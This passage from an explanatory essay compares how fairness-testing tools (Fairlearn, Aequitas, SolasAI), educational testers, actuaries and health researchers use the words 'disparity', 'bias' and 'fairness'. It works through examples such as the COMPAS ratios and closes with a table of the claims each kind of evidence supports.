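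Some recent papers still separate the DIF statistic from the judgment about fairness. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024) describes how the Duolingo English Test flags questions with DIF and sends them back for a fairness review. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) says that "not all DIF is an equity or validity concern". But a neutral term doesn't stop people from treating the statistic as a verdict. *FairTree* (2026), which adapts a DIF method to machine-learning models, treats biased results and discrimination as the consequence of ignoring DIF. The nursing question is a counterexample to that view.

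### Three software libraries, three vocabularies

SolasAI offers a "disparity testing" library but doesn't explain that name in its introduction. The closest it comes is saying that it took the terms "protected" and "reference" groups from its experience in litigation and regulatory compliance, and doesn't mean them to imply a "value judgement". Its language is less restrained elsewhere. It tells users that they can test for "bias or discrimination using widely accepted fairness metrics", and on the download page it calls its product algorithmic fairness software.

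One of the library's measures is closely related to DIF. Users can compare approval rates within segments, such as states or loan types, and test any remaining difference between groups with the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which belongs to the same family as the ETS statistic. ETS has a review process for deciding whether a remaining difference is fair. SolasAI's thresholds only identify disparities that "warrant further review", and the company leaves that review to its users.

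*Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the user guide for the open-source library Fairlearn, defines unfairness by harm to people instead of by cause or intent. Fairlearn's developers reason that causes such as prejudice in society and poor data are hard to tell apart and often reinforce each other. They avoid the word "bias" to keep such causes out of their definition of fairness. The library mainly covers two kinds of harm: withholding opportunities or resources, and working less well for some people than for others.

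On this definition, a market cause does not excuse a disparity. If women don't see a job ad because retailers outbid the employer, they miss the same opportunity as if the platform had predicted too few clicks from them. But someone has to decide what counts as a harm. A lender that refuses an applicant with a 20% default risk withholds a loan, but it may also spare the applicant a default.

Fairlearn quantifies fairness with "disparity metrics", which measure how far a model departs from a chosen standard of equal treatment. For example, if a model approves 60%, 55% and 45% of three groups, the demographic parity difference is the highest rate minus the lowest, or 15 percentage points. The arithmetic is the same as for an ordinary disparity test, but the term "demographic parity" implies that equal approval rates are the ideal.

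Another of Fairlearn's standards, bounded group loss, doesn't require equality at all:

average loss in group a ≤ ζ, for every group

The loss measures the model's error, and ζ is a limit that the analyst sets. In the earlier housing example, the typical error was 5% of the average price in the more expensive neighbourhood and 6.25% in the cheaper one. The model passes with a limit of 7%, despite the gap, but fails with a limit of 6% because the error in the cheaper neighbourhood is too high. This standard protects people from very poor predictions without rewarding a developer for making the more accurate predictions worse.

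Aequitas, a library from the University of Chicago, uses "bias" for the number itself. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, define bias as a group's result on some measure compared with the reference group's. The user then chooses a tolerance, τ, and the model counts as fair on that measure if

τ ≤ group's result ÷ reference group's result ≤ 1 ÷ τ

With τ at 0.8, the ratio has to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. In a worked example, Aequitas describes the software's steps as defining groups, calculating disparities and asserting fairness. The example uses the COMPAS risk scores from Broward County and counts anyone labelled medium or high risk as a predicted reoffender. Applying a τ of 0.8 to its figures gives these results:

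| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio | Between 0.8 and 1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share labelled medium or high risk | 58.8% | 34.8% | 1.69 | No |
| Share of people not rearrested who had that label | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.91 | No |
| Share of people rearrested who were labelled low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% | 0.59 | No |
| Share of people labelled medium or high risk who were not rearrested | 37.0% | 40.9% | 0.91 | Yes |
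| Share of people labelled low risk who were rearrested | 35.0% | 28.8% | 1.21 | Yes |

COMPAS is unfair on three measures and fair on two. It would pass all five if τ were 0.5, but only one if τ were 0.9. Saleiro and colleagues advise users to focus on wrongful positive predictions when a decision could hurt people, as detention does. They suggest looking at the share of harmless people whom the tool flags, the share of flagged people who turn out to be harmless, or both. COMPAS is unfair on the first of these measures (1.91) and fair on the second (0.91), so users need a reason other than the value of τ to prefer one.

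Aequitas uses "bias" to mean a measurement, educational testers use it to mean a judgement, and Fairlearn avoids the word. "The audit found bias" could therefore mean that a ratio differed from 1 or that a reviewer found something wrong.

### Valuation and insurance

In May 2025 MISMO, the mortgage industry's standards body, said it expected to release standards for "accuracy and fairness testing" of AVMs later that year. In April 2026 it announced that its common confidence score had reached the final stage of approval (MISMO, 2026). A brief search found no published standard for fairness testing, although one may exist.

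MISMO's *Automated Valuation Model (AVM) DWG*, a page about the working group responsible for the standard, lists best practices for complying with non-discrimination laws among the group's aims, which suggests a partly legal idea of fairness. If the standard only checks errors against sale prices, "equal accuracy testing" would be a more informative name because, as Tech Policy Press' *AI in Property Valuation* points out, even a perfectly accurate model would reflect today's discrimination.

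Actuaries have the most detailed vocabulary. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Discrimination* (2024) defines discrimination as any difference in the treatment of different classes of people and then separates three ways in which it can be objectionable:

| Term | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | Statistical evidence about outcomes doesn't support the difference | Higher premiums for red cars without evidence of higher costs |
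| Unlawful discrimination | The law forbids the difference, even if the data support it | Different car insurance prices for men and women in the European Union |
| Unjust discrimination | Society considers the difference undesirable | Higher life insurance premiums for victims of domestic abuse |

The Academy says that most unfair discrimination is also unjust, but that data can support some unjust discrimination. An actuary can therefore call a premium both fair and unjust. A critic can accept an insurer's point that a higher premium matches higher claims and still say that it compounds an injustice.

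The Academy's discussion of driving records shows how hard it can be to choose a label. It cites a study of 14 years of North Carolina traffic data, in which Black drivers were 63% more likely than White drivers to be stopped by police, and 95% more likely after adjusting for time on the road. A Black driver may therefore have more recorded violations than an equally safe White driver and pay more for insurance. The higher price can be criticized as unjust even if the violations predict claims correctly, and it is also actuarially unfair if they overstate the Black driver's risk.

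The vocabulary also has drawbacks. Actuaries call a price difference that follows risk "fair discrimination", which people outside the profession could easily take as moral approval. There is no fixed test for "unjust" because it depends on what society finds undesirable, a definition the Academy describes as evolving. Chibanda writes that the insurance debate had focused on unfair discrimination before various groups introduced the terms "proxy discrimination" and "disparate impact" in 2020. Chibanda thinks actuaries need to follow these changes because the definitions directly affect their work.

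### Where "disparity" already means injustice

In health research, "disparity" is often a moral term. The US government's Healthy People programme has reserved "health disparity" for differences closely linked to social, economic or environmental disadvantage, so older people's higher rate of heart disease would not usually count. The related goal of health equity is openly moral. A working group of the American Academy of Actuaries uses a definition in which everyone has a "fair and just opportunity to be as healthy as possible".

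Some definitions of disparity also exclude part of the measured gap. The US Institute of Medicine's 2003 definition excludes differences in the quality of care that come from access to care, clinical need or patients' preferences. Suppose 70% of White patients and 55% of Black patients with a condition have an operation, and clinical need and preferences account for 5 of the 15 percentage points. A user of SolasAI's library would report a disparity of 15 points, while a health researcher using the institute's definition would report 10.

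Traag and Waltman similarly use "disparity" only for an unjustified causal effect. A hospital that reports a "disparity" in its model's predictions may therefore seem to be admitting an injustice when it only means that two averages differ. The simplest remedy is to define the word at first use or to write "difference" instead.

### Reasons to say "disparity"

Someone could choose the term "disparity testing" because a gap may be a market effect, though a brief search found no organisation that gives this as its reason. It is sensible to measure a gap separately from judging whether it is unfair, since an analyst who finds a $60,000 gap in valuations doesn't yet know whether the model, the houses or the buyers caused it. But measuring the gap isn't enough. The analyst would need evidence that the market caused it, and critics such as Hellman would still object if the market was passing on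 the effects of an earlier wrong.

A better reason to say "disparity" is that it is more precise. Two analysts with the same data and formula will get the same adverse impact ratio, whatever they think a lender owes its applicants. The word also discourages hasty conclusions from small samples. In an example from the Academy, a company interviews three of ten male applicants and one of six female applicants. The ratio is 0.56, which the Academy calls a flag for more tests and review. If the company had interviewed one more woman, the ratio would have been 1.11. Even if it had picked its four interviewees at random, at most one would have been a woman about half the time, so "unfair" would be far too strong a word for the result.

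Legal caution is a weaker reason for saying "disparity". SolasAI warns that its software doesn't provide legal advice, and a company might prefer not to describe its own model as unfair in writing. But in a disparate impact case, a worker has to prove the disparity first, so a ratio of 0.70 is just as useful to the worker's lawyer under the heading "disparity test" as under "fairness test".

The main objection to a neutral word like "disparity" is that it lets people put off judging fairness indefinitely. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, an employer complies by publishing its ratios even if nobody reviews them. A neutral word can also make a serious harm sound like a technical detail. Readers can't tell from "a disparity in ad delivery" that qualified women never heard about a job.

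ETS avoids much of this problem through its procedure for tests that people have already taken. It sets a deadline, brings in reviewers who have no stake in the question, and removes the question if they find that it may be unfair. A lender could similarly require independent reviewers to approve a model with a large disparity before its release. This would be harder for the lender, because ETS can drop one question and still score the test, while removing an important variable may make a credit model much less accurate.

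### Reasons to say "fairness"

Analysts who say "fairness testing" make clear why they are measuring the gap. They are also under pressure to state a standard. Huang and Hooker, who call their own method fairness testing, note that existing approaches often measure disparities without referring to an explicit idea of fairness. An insurer that has to name its standard can't switch from comparing average premiums to comparing average errors after seeing which looks better.

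But many people will take a pass to mean that the model is fair in general, which no test can show. In *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of their textbook, Barocas and colleagues write that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that analysts need moral reasoning and knowledge of the field to choose one. Fairlearn similarly warns that fairness metrics miss some aspects of fairness, such as whether people went through a proper procedure.

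The meaning of "fairness" also varies, even within educational testing. *Realizing fairness through accessibility for all test takers and for specific groups* (2025) lists several views in the profession's 2014 standards, including equal treatment during the test, freedom from measurement bias and access to what the test measures. A DIF analysis mainly addresses measurement bias, so a test with no DIF could still be unfair to a blind student who can't read the questions. ETS notes in its guidelines that traditional views of fairness relied on tools such as DIF to avoid harm, while a growing number of specialists want tests to actively promote equity. An exam could therefore meet the older standard of fairness but not the newer one.

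These objections apply mainly when analysts use "fairness" without explaining it. "The model passed our fairness test" is a poor description of a valuation audit, but "average errors against sale prices were within 2% in both neighbourhoods" is a good one. A reader who thinks sale prices are unjust can accept the second description and still reject the model. "Disparity" is the better word for a measured gap if the analyst defines it, and "fairness" is the better word for a verdict if the analyst states the standard and the tolerance and gives reasons for both.

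### What each kind of evidence lets an analyst say

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports | Sentence that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Average valuations differ by $60,000 between two neighbourhoods | "The model's valuations are $60,000 lower on average in one neighbourhood." | "The model undervalues homes in that neighbourhood." |
| A gap in approval rates is statistically significant | "Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap." | "The lender discriminates." |
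| A gap is not significant in a sample of 20 people per group | "There are too few applicants to tell whether the lender's approval rates differ." | "The lender treats both groups alike." |
| The whole confidence interval lies within a tolerance set in advance | "The gap is probably smaller than the stated tolerance." | "The model is fair." |
| Average signed error against sale prices is zero in both neighbourhoods | "On average, the model matches sale prices in both neighbourhoods." | "Discrimination has no effect on the valuations." |
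| A price gap disappears among people with the same credit score | "People with the same score pay the same on average, whatever their group." | "The lender's prices are fair to both groups." |
| A gap remains after the analyst holds recorded characteristics constant | "The recorded characteristics don't fully explain the gap." | "Discrimination explains the rest." |
| The same ad reaches a different mix of men and women when only its budget changes | "The budget affects who sees this ad." | "Market forces explain every gap in who sees ads." |
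| A test question shows DIF, and reviewers trace it to something irrelevant to the test | "This question is biased for this purpose." | "The whole test is biased." |
| A disparity exceeds the limit under a named standard, and the analyst defends both the standard and the limit | "The model is unfair by this standard." | "The model is unfair by any standard." |
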